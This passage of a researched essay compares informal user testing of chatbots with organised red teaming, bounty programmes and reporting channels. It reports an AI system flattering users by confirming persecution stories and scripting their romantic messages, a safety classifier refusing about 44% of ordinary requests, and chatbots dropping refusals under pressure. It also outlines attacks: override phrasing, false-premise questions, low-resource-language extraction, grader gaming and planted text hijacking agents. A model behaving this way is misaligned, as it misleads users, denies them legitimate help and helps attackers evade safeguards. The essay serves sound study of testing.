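Even when a user recognises a failure, others may not hear of it. In January 2019, more than a year before the protests about race, a Twitter user pointed out that the same cropping program had cut off the heads of two women in a picture but kept those of the two men beside them. Hardly anyone joined in. The two users who complained had similarly large followings, so audience size does not explain the difference. Shen and colleagues suggest that public attention to racial justice in 2020 may have helped the later complaint, but they leave the question open.

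Strong evidence doesn't guarantee publicity either. Booking.com guests found that giving a hotel the lowest mark for everything produced an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check this by filling in the form. But the site gave guests no way to talk to one another, so they put their warnings in hotel reviews, and the problem got little publicity. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1.

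On the review site Yelp, by contrast, many small business owners suspected that the company hid favourable reviews of businesses that refused to advertise. The owners had a discussion forum, and their income was at stake. Their complaint drew wide publicity and led to lawsuits, but the lawsuits failed and nobody proved the bias.

Each conversation with a chatbot is private, so other people learn of a failure only if the user posts it somewhere else. Users may bother to post a funny or shocking reply, but they seldom bother to post a slightly wrong answer about a tax form, even if thousands of people get the same one.

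### Who is missing among the testers

Members of some groups, such as speakers of a particular dialect or people with a particular disability, can recognise certain failures more easily than others can. If the group is small and its members also probe less than other people, very few testers will come from it.

Suppose that a group makes up 5% of users and that its members probe at a third of the rate of everyone else. Its share of the people who probe is

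(0.05 × ⅓) ÷ (0.05 × ⅓ + 0.95) ≈ 1.7%.

Out of 10,000 people who probe, about 172 belong to the group, compared with 500 if its members probed as much as others. Suppose only members of the group would recognise a certain failure, and each tester from the group has a 1 in 200 chance of coming across it. The chance that none of them finds it is about 42% with 172 testers, compared with about 8% with 500.

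A gap of that size in probing is plausible. Women in the UK survey were half as likely as men to have pressed a chatbot after a refusal, and the Korean graduates who tested for prejudice against themselves found the testing distressing. But nobody has measured how much most other groups probe. An organised programme could recruit more people from a group that rarely volunteers, but only if its organisers realised the group was missing.

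People outside a group can sometimes recognise failures that affect it. For example, the Twitter user who set off the complaints of racial bias in the cropping program was the person whose face it had kept. The calculation applies most strongly to failures that look harmless to outsiders, such as a mistranslated greeting or a joke that relies on an old insult.

### Failures that one chat cannot show

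Even a tester from the affected group may miss some failures, because they show only when different users' results are compared. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent that books a flight with two stops instead of a direct one because of a stereotype about what the traveller is willing to pay. The ticket seems reasonable, so the traveller has no reason to suspect that someone else would have got a better one.

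Sometimes two people can compare their results. One case that Shen and colleagues collected began when a technology entrepreneur noticed that his credit limit on the Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. A gap that wide is easy to notice, but one couple's results cannot establish a pattern.

Detecting smaller differences requires many more people. Suppose a chatbot recommends the cheaper of two treatments to 30% of one group and 20% of another. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group, all asking the same question, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A group of users could organise that, but it would be much closer to a research project than to posting screenshots.

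A single tester can partly check whether a chatbot treats people differently by changing a name or an age in the prompt and repeating the question many times. This is harder when the chatbot adapts to what it has learned about each user, because changing the name does not reproduce another person's months of conversation. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that such a chatbot has no single behaviour to test, and that tests without a user's history can miss what its users experience.

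The user's judgement can change as well. Cha imagines someone who at first appreciates food recommendations from their own culture, but later feels that the chatbot is reducing them to a stereotype. Two people from the same group might also disagree about whether a reply was harmful. Cha is making an argument and did not measure how common such harms are. If Cha is right, though, daily users could notice things that a visiting expert would miss, provided they think about their past conversations and don't only test the chatbot in new ones.

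Harm that builds up slowly may be the hardest for users to report, because they may like what is happening. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their own moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

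The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At that rate, 10 million conversations would include up to 10,000 such cases. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and told the user how many hours to wait before replying.

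Among conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A company that relied on these ratings would mistake some of the most worrying conversations for some of the best. Some users did regret messages that Claude had drafted for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", but only after sending them.

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm, and in most cases could not tell whether harm followed. They found that risky conversations became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, possibly because Claude, its users, or the kind of person who sends feedback had changed. To protect privacy, they examined each conversation separately, so even they could not follow a false belief that grew over many chats.

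## How does informal testing compare with organised red teaming?

An organiser can compare many people's results, which a single user usually can't. Before the 2023 red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON, its lead organiser, Rumman Chowdhury, described informal testing as "kind of a scattershot approach", TRT World reported. Chowdhury said that users found something, it spread on Twitter, and the company might then fix it if it was bad enough or the person drawing attention to it was influential.

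The table sets the steps of an organised programme beside what informal testing has in their place.

| Step | Organised programme | Informal testing |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Organisers list the failures to look for | Users look for whatever occurs to them |
| Recruitment | Organisers invite, select or admit people | Users choose themselves, and nobody knows how many there are |
| Access | Often a special interface, sometimes an unreleased version | The public chatbot, with the risk of losing an account |
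| Instructions | Shared tasks, rules and time limits | None |
| Pay | A fee, a prize or a payment for each finding | None, apart from attention |
| Recording | A log of every message | A few screenshots |
| Judging | Judges or a program apply one standard | The tester decides, then anyone who reads the post |
| Repair | The maker receives the findings and may act on them | The maker may notice a post that spreads |
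| Publication | A report, often late and short of detail | Immediate or never |

### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

The 2023 event lasted two and a half days. According to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), 2,244 people took part on 156 laptops. Each participant had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible, on models from eight companies. The tasks included getting a model to do a sum wrongly, invent a landmark, or call one group of people less valuable than another. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

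The organisers presented the tasks in random order, but participants still spread their effort unevenly. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,350 conversations on the most popular task, which was to extract a hidden credit card number. The least popular, with 191, was to show that a model had overcorrected for prejudice and was treating a majority and a minority group inconsistently. Some of this gap may come from people starting a new conversation after each failed attempt, but participants probably also skipped tasks they found dull or difficult, as people do at home.

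Unlike informal testers, the organisers kept records of failed attempts. Of 17,469 conversations, participants submitted 6,384 that they believed had succeeded, and the organisers accepted 2,702. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) gives this as 15.5% of all conversations. It is also 42% of submissions, though the slides print 45.39%, which does not match their own counts. ITPro Today reported the share of submissions accepted for several tasks.

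| Task: get the model to … | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| do a sum wrongly | 1,668 | 76% |
| describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| treat groups inconsistently through overcorrection | 191 | 40% |
| call one group less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The contest's organisers agreed with participants on 76% of submissions claiming that a model had got a sum wrong. This is not the models' error rate, because people submitted only what they thought had worked. The organisers disagreed with four in five submissions about human rights violations, and they did not accept 58% of submissions overall. People testing at home may be more careful, since contest prizes encourage participants to submit doubtful attempts, but nobody checks a home tester's claim before it goes online.

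The full log also shows that telling a chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed all 580 times participants tried it. Questions that contained a false claim worked much better. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, and the chatbot described the country's large reserves of ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer.

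Ordinary users mention their preferences in passing when they question a chatbot, without meaning any harm. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces a summary in which the organisers warn that this may lead the chatbot to tell users what they want to hear.

### Most testers still choose themselves

The DEF CON participants took part voluntarily. About 2,500 people queued on the opening day, mainly because they were already at a hacker conference. The organisers also recruited some participants by sponsoring 220 community college students and members of groups that technology companies often overlook, about a tenth of the total. One partner, Black Tech Street, brought more than 60 Black and Brown residents of the historic Greenwood district. The slides do not separate the recruits' results from the others', so they can't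 show whether the recruits found different failures.

A ten-day contest in September 2025 shows how much volunteers still select themselves after they sign up. It was run by HackerOne, which arranges for hackers to test its clients' software, and Hack The Box, a security training company. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 were active. About 98% of the active players solved the first of the 11 tasks, and 34% solved the last.

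However, a player counted as active only after solving at least one task. The 98% therefore excludes those who tried but solved nothing and those who registered but never began. Of all registered players, 42% solved the first task. The 74 players who solved the last task were 15% of those registered, 34% of active players and 44% of the 170 active players who opened it, so the success rate depends on who counts as having taken part.

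Nearly all of those successes came from a committed group. Of the 124 entrants who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved the last one. Of the 93 who solved fewer, 46 opened it and only one succeeded. If informal testers resemble these volunteers, a few will find most of the difficult failures and many will find none.

Some organisers select from their volunteers, which can make the group less typical still. In 2024 the charity Humane Intelligence helped to run a red-teaming exercise for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). For a later exercise at a security conference, the organisers drew the team from the 30 highest scorers. Selecting the volunteers who are best at breaking chatbots is a sensible way to find failures, but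 the results show little about what an ordinary user would run into.

Organisers reduce self-selection by deciding which people they need and recruiting them. Kim and colleagues recruited graduates who had already been hurt by a prejudice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recruited by language for its 2024 challenge, which Kennedy and colleagues describe and which covered nine countries and their languages.

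IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) describes a chatbot that disclosed protected information in English only after more than an hour and 58 techniques, but did so immediately in response to a plain question in Khmer. IMDA suggests that the chatbot had been trained on less Khmer and did not connect different phrases for the same secret. This is a single case, so it does not give a failure rate for either language. But a programme with only English speakers would have missed how easily the chatbot disclosed the information in Khmer.

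### What a log of every attempt adds

Organisers who record every attempt can calculate how often a model fails, but the rate depends on what they count as an attempt. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses Crucible, a platform that hosts security challenges for people to solve by attacking language models. There, 1.97% of messages succeeded as attacks, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took up. A company can use the first figure to judge the risk from a single message and the second to judge the risk from a person who keeps trying.

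The choice of challenge also affects the overall success rate. On Crucible, 28% of attempts at the easiest challenge succeeded, compared with 0.03% at the hardest, which attracted 55,201 attempts, roughly a quarter of the total. Excluding the hardest challenge would raise the overall rate from 1.97% to about 2.6% without any change in the models.

Large contests can collect many attempts. The AI security company Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in which people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. About 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded. The prizes totalled $171,800, less than ten cents per attempt.

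### Invited testers and a grading system

Anthropic chose its testers more carefully when it ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for faults they find, to test new protections for Claude. The protections were classifiers, programs that read users' messages and the model's replies and block dangerous material. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), 800 people applied and the company invited 405, after considering their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. Those invited included university professors and experienced contractors, but also motivated newcomers.

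Only 183 of the invited people were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 messages and were blocked at least three times. So even here, more than half took little or no part. The active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours testing, about 26 hours each, though the total could plausibly be anywhere from 3,200 to 7,400 hours.

Anthropic asked testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions on a subject. It set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, explained how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a report. Testers sent in 113 reports. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, although some did extract harmful information.

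A language model graded the answers against a checklist of points that an unprotected model had made. The most successful testers mostly exploited the checklist. Some reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to include many of the listed points. The researchers concluded that people attack the weakest part of a system, here the grading. Payment adds to the temptation, since these testers earned money for satisfying the checklist even if the answer wouldn't have helped anyone do harm. Informal testers who post for an audience face a similar temptation.

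Access to the system helped Anthropic interpret what testers found. One report seemed to show success on all ten questions. Anthropic investigated and found a cause that a user at home could not have discovered. A programming error had let some text through after a classifier had flagged it.

The testers had been asking for forbidden material, so they were poorly placed to notice that this version also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it useless as a product. Anyone who asked it for a recipe or help with a letter would have found that out within a few messages. Anthropic later built classifiers that raised the refusal rate on ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. It measured this increase on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, because red teaming could not measure it.

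### Breaking a meal planner and planning a meal

NIST tried to combine the two kinds of evidence in a pilot called ARIA. The exercise with 457 entrants was the pilot's red-teaming part. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for three everyday tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and planning travel. Each task stood in for something more serious. Plot spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a chatbot should not reveal.

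The instructions NIST (2025) published gave red teamers and field testers very different tasks. Red teamers had to make the meal planner recommend something the user could not eat, or withhold food information it should have given. Field testers, playing ordinary users, told the planner about their diet and continued until they had what they needed. NIST also sent every application a short list of fixed prompts. It expected field testing to show what people actually encounter, and "whether, how often, and for whom" it makes a difference.

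The pilot report gives example scores for three applications on a scale of 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is unreliable.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Red teaming produced the highest score for only one of the three chatbots. The television guide looked worst in ordinary use, and the meal planner looked worst on the fixed prompts. A company that commissioned only red teaming would have seen rather similar scores for all three.

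These differences need care because NIST did not base all the scores on the same kinds of data. The scores for red teaming and field testing combine trained annotators' labels with the testers' own questionnaire answers, and the two groups filled in different questionnaires. The television guide's high field-testing score comes largely from the testers' answers. On the annotators' labels alone, red teaming scored higher than field testing for all three applications, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. There were also only three fixed prompts for television, five for travel and eight for meals. The meal planner's 6.30 might be due more to those eight prompts than to the planner.

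Judging whether an application had broken its rules proved difficult even with written rules and trained staff. The annotator could not tell in 111 of 741 judgements (15%). People who judge their own screenshots rarely report that they can't tell, perhaps because an unclear result isn't worth posting.

### Asking every chatbot the same questions

Researchers can measure how often chatbots mislead people who simply want an answer. They write a list of ordinary questions, put them all to each chatbot, check every reply and calculate what share are misleading. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested this way with questions that voters ask.

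NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to these questions one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. A voter's risk of getting a wrong or outdated answer therefore depended mostly on which chatbot they used.

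Anthropic objected that the researchers had asked Claude some questions through its programming interface, where important safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. This kind of objection can apply to any organised test that does not use the product as the public does, but not to informal testing, because informal testers have access only to the public product.

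The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, ran a similar test on six models, with 400 prompts for each. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of the answers to neutral questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, though more than half of these were only incomplete or unclear. ISD judged that 12% of all the answers could seriously mislead a voter. Either number could truthfully be reported as the failure rate, so a failure rate needs a definition of failure as well as a denominator. ISD also kept its neutral questions apart from a smaller set of adversarial ones about disputed claims, because a combined rate would have described a mixture of users that doesn't exist.

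Researchers can repeat a fixed list of questions to see whether a chatbot has changed. During the 2024 presidential campaign, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025). With informal testing, a rise in posted failures could mean that the chatbot has got worse, that more people are testing it, or that a joke has become popular.

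NPR also tested chatbots itself. Its journalists posed as three New York voters, one liberal, one conservative and one independent, and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the journalists pressed them, saying they were short of time, every chatbot except Gemini produced a list of candidates after two or three prompts. The follow-up prompts showed that four of the chatbots were easily persuaded to drop their refusals, which a list of single questions would have missed. Because the test used only three invented voters in one state, it could not establish how often that happens.

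A fixed list of questions also limits which failures a test can find. If 14% of a test's 200 answers are wrong, the margin of error from chance is about five percentage points either way. That margin does not account for the possibility that voters ask different questions. But once users have found a failure that no list included, such as the one with the car wash question, researchers can add it to a list and measure how common it is.

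### Vague aims and thin reports

The comparison so far has favoured organised testing, partly because it has drawn on programmes that published their methods. Feffer and colleagues looked for public information about six early programmes, five run by AI companies and one at DEF CON. Some tested for specific risks, such as those to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The broad aim was meant to encourage variety, but some testers who were short of time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Teams recruited from the public tended to pick easy targets, so harder subjects may have gone untested. Specialists had more time and chose different risks.

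Only three of the six programmes published specific examples of failures, and only one released its full record of 38,961 attacks. Companies usually disclosed what they paid members of the public but not what they paid specialists. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "security theater" when companies or governments present it as the answer to every risk. They could judge only what the companies had disclosed, so the red teaming may have been better than the reports suggest.

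Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of a successful attack helps other attackers until the maker has repaired the fault. But this does not justify leaving out how many attempts the testers made, who they were or which version they tested, since none of that would help an attacker. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a programme. Several cover these details, and others cover whether anyone could reproduce the exercise and who is responsible for the repairs.

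The DEF CON event published far more than most, but it had these problems too. The AI companies helped to design the tasks used to test their own models. Staff from two of them, Google and Cohere, co-wrote the report, and the organisers' partners read it before publication. The organisers state that they did the analysis independently. Their dataset does not show which company's model gave which reply, so readers could not tell which chatbot was weakest. A ranking might have been unfair anyway, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training while others added extra layers of protection. The report appeared in April 2024, eight months after the event. A user's screenshot is poor evidence in most respects, but it usually shows which chatbot gave the reply and can appear the same day.

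For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) studied how organisations affect red teaming. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, in technology companies, universities, government projects and specialist firms. More than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women. Ren and colleagues found that resistance and inertia within organisations weakened red teaming, and that organisers paid too little attention to the people who would use the product. Subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release.

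By then, those users find the failures themselves. Ren and colleagues recommend studying users' needs beforehand and testing throughout development. Seventeen interviews, some obtained through participants' own contacts, cannot show how common these problems are in China or elsewhere, but they suggest why a company with a paid team might still miss what its customers notice. Similarly, the educators Xiao and colleagues studied failed to try what their students would do.

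Kennedy and colleagues accept that a company's own testers may resemble one another and prefer the company's categories of harm. They argue that a government body should organise exercises open to a whole country, which would bring in testers who know how people there live and speak. Their paper explains the workings of exercises run by Humane Intelligence, to which several of them belong. It does not compare the findings with those of an in-house team. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) adds that public participation can also serve to make people more aware of how these systems might fail. An event could do that without discovering anything the company did not know.

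Organisers have also become stricter about what counts as a finding. At DEF CON in 2024, 495 hackers tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the institute paid hackers for the findings it decided called for a change to the model's documentation, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). The aim was to discover major flaws instead of isolated jailbreaks, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, which was written by the winner of the prize for the best single submission and published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, also from CSET, calls this attention to process and rigour a step in the right direction. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. These efforts address the complaint about method better than the complaint about secrecy, because a company can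 still test privately and publish nothing.

### Volunteers and recruits on the same system

None of the programmes described here gave unrecruited volunteers and recruited testers the same version of a chatbot, with the same tasks and the same judges. The testing of Anthropic's classifiers comes closest. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the invited group's work on a prototype, and in February 2025 the company also opened an eight-level challenge to the public. The Decoder (2025) reported that one participant had passed all eight levels within six days, after about 3,700 hours of effort and 300,000 messages. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by then.

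The public did better than the invited experts, and in less time, but any of several differences might explain this. The invited group faced ten questions rather than eight levels, and its test of success was stricter because one approach had to work on every question. The classifiers had probably changed in between, and the public could have included people from the invited group.

Most claims that one kind of testing finds more failures than the other are hard to interpret, because organised programmes and informal testing differ in several ways at once. They differ in who tests, how long they spend, what they are paid, which systems or behaviours they target and how the results are judged. If an organised programme reports more failures, it may have recruited better testers, or it may only have kept better logs.

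A fair comparison would have both groups test the same version over the same period, record every message and have judges assess the results without knowing who produced them. The overlap between the groups' findings could also be used to estimate how many failures both missed, which neither group could do alone. Suppose volunteers find 40 distinct failures, recruits find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The recruits found 12 of the volunteers' 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all failures, the total is about 100. Together the two groups found 58, so about 42 remain.

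Comparing the list of failures found by volunteers with the list found by recruited testers could give an estimate of how many failures exist in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With chatbots, the estimate would be rough. Some failures are easy for anyone to find, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low. If volunteers look for jokes while recruits look for security flaws, the lists overlap less and the estimate is too high.

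## What happens to the failures users find, and what would make them more useful?

A failure a user finds usually stays in the chatbot until the chatbot's maker learns of it. The user can report it to the maker through a feedback button or bounty programme, or tell others through a public post, an incident database or a journalist.

Many people don't know which of these routes exist. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Many researchers who study such flaws didn't know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who tests a chatbot for fun is probably even less likely to know about them. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason many jailbreaks end up on social media.

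### Telling the maker

The simplest way to report a failure is through a button or form supplied by the chatbot's maker. OpenAI's form for reporting content has 12 to 15 fields and collects fewer kinds of information than any other system in the comparison. Longpre and colleagues found no provision for sharing these reports with other organisations or publishing them. If the same flaw affects several companies' chatbots, the user has to report it to each company separately.

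Developers told the researchers they need to know which model and version the person used, how they reached it (for example, through the website or another company's product) and where they were, because laws differ by place. Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. A button inside the chatbot could attach much of this automatically. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, all of Google's AI products have a built-in way to report bad content, and reports should include the model and the context.

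Companies reveal little about who reads these reports. On Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounty programmes, OpenAI stated in 2024 that its researchers could use reports sent through the right form to improve the model. Anthropic invites people who encounter jailbreaks or other safety problems to email it with enough detail to repeat them. In its May 2026 rules, it promises to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, but sets no deadline for answering emails about safety problems. These statements describe the companies' intentions and don't show how many reports lead to a repair.

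### Telling everybody else

A public post contains whatever the user chose to include, often just a screenshot, and the maker's response may depend on who is complaining. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023), 12 practitioners from nine technology companies described how they involved users in testing AI products. One said that the response depended on users' "yelling power", and that if a large group of researchers at a major institution and a single user at a community college both raised concerns, the business team would have to put the researchers first.

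Publicity can also change how a company works. One practitioner's employer began involving users in testing only after bad publicity. Users protested about Twitter's picture-cropping program in 2020, and the next year Twitter held a contest for finding harmful biases in the program.

But publicity makes companies wary too. Another practitioner had invited users to test a model, and some of them looked for the worst output they could get and turned it into a story for social media instead of reporting it. Six of the 12 doubted that their organisations would fully accept testing by users, because of the risk to their reputation.

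An incident database keeps a more lasting record than a post. People can report any company's system to the AI Incident Database, anonymously if they wish, and it makes the reports public. Its form has 19 fields, seven of them required, while the longest form Longpre and colleagues examined has 53. They found no arrangement for passing the database's reports to other organisations, so a chatbot's maker may have to look for them.

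Databases also differ in what they accept. The researchers define an incident as a real event that has caused harm, a loss or a breach of policy, and a hazard as a set of conditions that could lead to one. A false answer that made someone miss a deadline is an incident. The car wash answer is hard to fit into either category unless somebody acts on it.

A journalist can repeat the user's question, ask the company for an explanation and publish both. When NPR reported on wrong answers about voting, Anthropic responded by questioning how the researchers had tested Claude. Such a reply does not show whether anyone fixed the fault. Google says in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that journalists, academics and security researchers may report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons in its products, although it prefers detailed reports through its bounty programme.

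### What bounty programmes pay for

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. Much of it concerns agents, AI systems that act for a user, for instance by browsing the web or sending email. OpenAI pays for reports of planted text that hijacks another person's agent, and of other harmful actions by agents. It also pays for reports of flaws that reveal the company's confidential information and of ways to get around account controls, such as a ban. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the highest payment is $7,500, for reports of serious problems that recur consistently, with a suggested fix.

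OpenAI treats general jailbreaks as out of scope, such as making a model use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may make case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. These rules exclude most of the failures informal testers find, however often they occur.

OpenAI also requires that an attack that hijacks agents work at least 50% of the time. Suppose text hidden on a web page hijacks 2% of the agents that read it. A tester who tries the attack ten times has an 82% chance of seeing it fail every time, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it work five times or more. This attack doesn't meet the requirement, yet if 10,000 people's agents read the page, the attacker takes over about 200 of them. An attack that works half the time does meet it, even if only 100 agents read the page and the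 attacker takes over about 50.

The threshold does make reports easier to check. If an attack works half the time, the company's staff have a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once in five tries. If it works 2% of the time, the chance is about 10%. OpenAI could reduce this problem without accepting every rare failure by asking for a complete log of attempts. A tester who recorded 20 hijackings in 1,000 tries would have good evidence of a rate near 2%, and staff could repeat the test automatically.

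Google told bug hunters that a reward programme was the wrong format for problems with content, SecurityWeek reports. Anthropic similarly limits its public bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts.

Companies pay for jailbreaks through programmes that people must apply to join. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted testers look for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a prize for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

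| Programme | What earns the highest payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | A serious, consistently reproducible flaw with a suggested remedy | $7,500 |
| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program | An attack that changes a victim's account or data in a leading product | $20,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty | The first universal jailbreak for all ten questions | $25,000 |
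| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | A new universal jailbreak on biological threats | $35,000 |

The amounts make sense if the companies are paying to prevent the worst harm. But a person who notices that a chatbot regularly gives wrong advice about a tax form has almost no chance of being paid by any of these programmes.

### Is informal testing unpaid work?

Critics argue that companies get free labour from users and leave them with the risks. In the WeAudit study, Deng and colleagues argue that companies should pay users when they benefit from their testing, especially users from marginalised groups. The study had 45 students look for bias in a picture generator, and on average they tried five sets of prompts for every report they submitted. Many who tried a lot of prompts but reported little wrote reports that practitioners singled out as valuable. A company that paid per report would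 therefore overlook much of the work.

It is less clear how much companies gain from testing they did not request. The researchers had recruited these students, shown them examples and given them a form designed for practitioners. An unsolicited screenshot needs much more work before anyone can use it, and nobody seems to have measured how often one leads to a fix. The complaint about risk is better supported. Users can lose their accounts for testing safeguards, and the Korean graduates who tested chatbots for prejudice against themselves became distressed even though they had support and were paid.

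The other side replies that people test chatbots freely and enjoy it, as many of the enthusiasts interviewed by Inie and colleagues did. Unlike employees, they choose their own hours and what to try. But this argument does not apply to people who test out of concern for their own group, or once a company assigns the task. All 12 practitioners in the 2023 interviews by Deng and colleagues said that their teams paid the people they recruited.

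Another objection is that pay changes what people look for. In Anthropic's test of its classifiers, for example, some of the most successful testers exploited the grading system. Companies also struggle to decide what to pay for. One practitioner's team considered rewarding users who gave plenty of good feedback, but dropped the idea because it could not define "good amounts" or "quality". A practitioner in the WeAudit study pointed out that people paid for their time could pretend to explore.

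Payment can also be meant to change what people look for. Another practitioner suggested bonuses for testing topics that others had neglected. None of the studies described here gave paid and unpaid people the same task, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The last argument for leaving informal testing unpaid is that its findings stay public, whereas payment often comes with secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement and cannot reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit. A user who posts a failure can still embarrass the company, which the practitioners' accounts suggest can matter.

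Publishing an error such as a wrong train time is easier to defend than publishing a jailbreak, because it only warns other users, whereas a jailbreak can help attackers. In the 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a compromise from computer security, which gives a company a fixed period to repair a fault and lets the finder publish it if the company misses the deadline. Anthropic supports publishing security flaws in principle, but asks finders to wait for its written confirmation and sets no date after which they may publish without it.

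### Why reports are hard to act on

Even a company that wants to use reports from users may not know how. Some of the practitioners in the 2023 interviews had received reports with too little detail or context, and others had received more reports than they could read. One, who was used to checking statistics on thousands of labels from paid workers, asked how to find the most valuable information in thousands of written reports.

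Counting votes can hide the problem a company wants to find. If 38 people see nothing wrong with a sentence and the 39th finds it offensive, the usual method is to discard the 39th answer. But that person may be the only one from the group the sentence insults, or may have misread it. To tell the difference, the company needs to know why the person objected, and perhaps something about their background. All 12 practitioners said that privacy and legal concerns made such information hard to collect.

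Managers wanted numbers. When one practitioner could not say what percentage of users disliked a product's recommendations and offered "a complex story" instead, a product manager called this distracting and counterproductive. The same practitioner said that data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve research with a new community. That evidence did not exist because the company had never treated the community as users.

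All the interviewees were already committed to this work, and most worked for large American companies. The interviews took place before many companies had much experience with chatbots. The difficulties they described may be worse at companies without such staff, though better tools may since have eased some of them.

### Investigating and deliberating

WeAudit, the website that Deng and colleagues built for people testing AI, addresses several of these difficulties. It divides the work into two connected cycles, investigation and deliberation. When investigating, people try prompts, inspect the results, reflect on whether those results could harm anyone and write a report. When deliberating, they discuss one another's reports and check whether others understand the problem. They can also get ideas for new prompts from these discussions.

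The website shows the results of two prompts side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The report form has separate questions about what the person saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a good result would look like. Practitioners found the last answer useful mainly because it clarified what the person had objected to.

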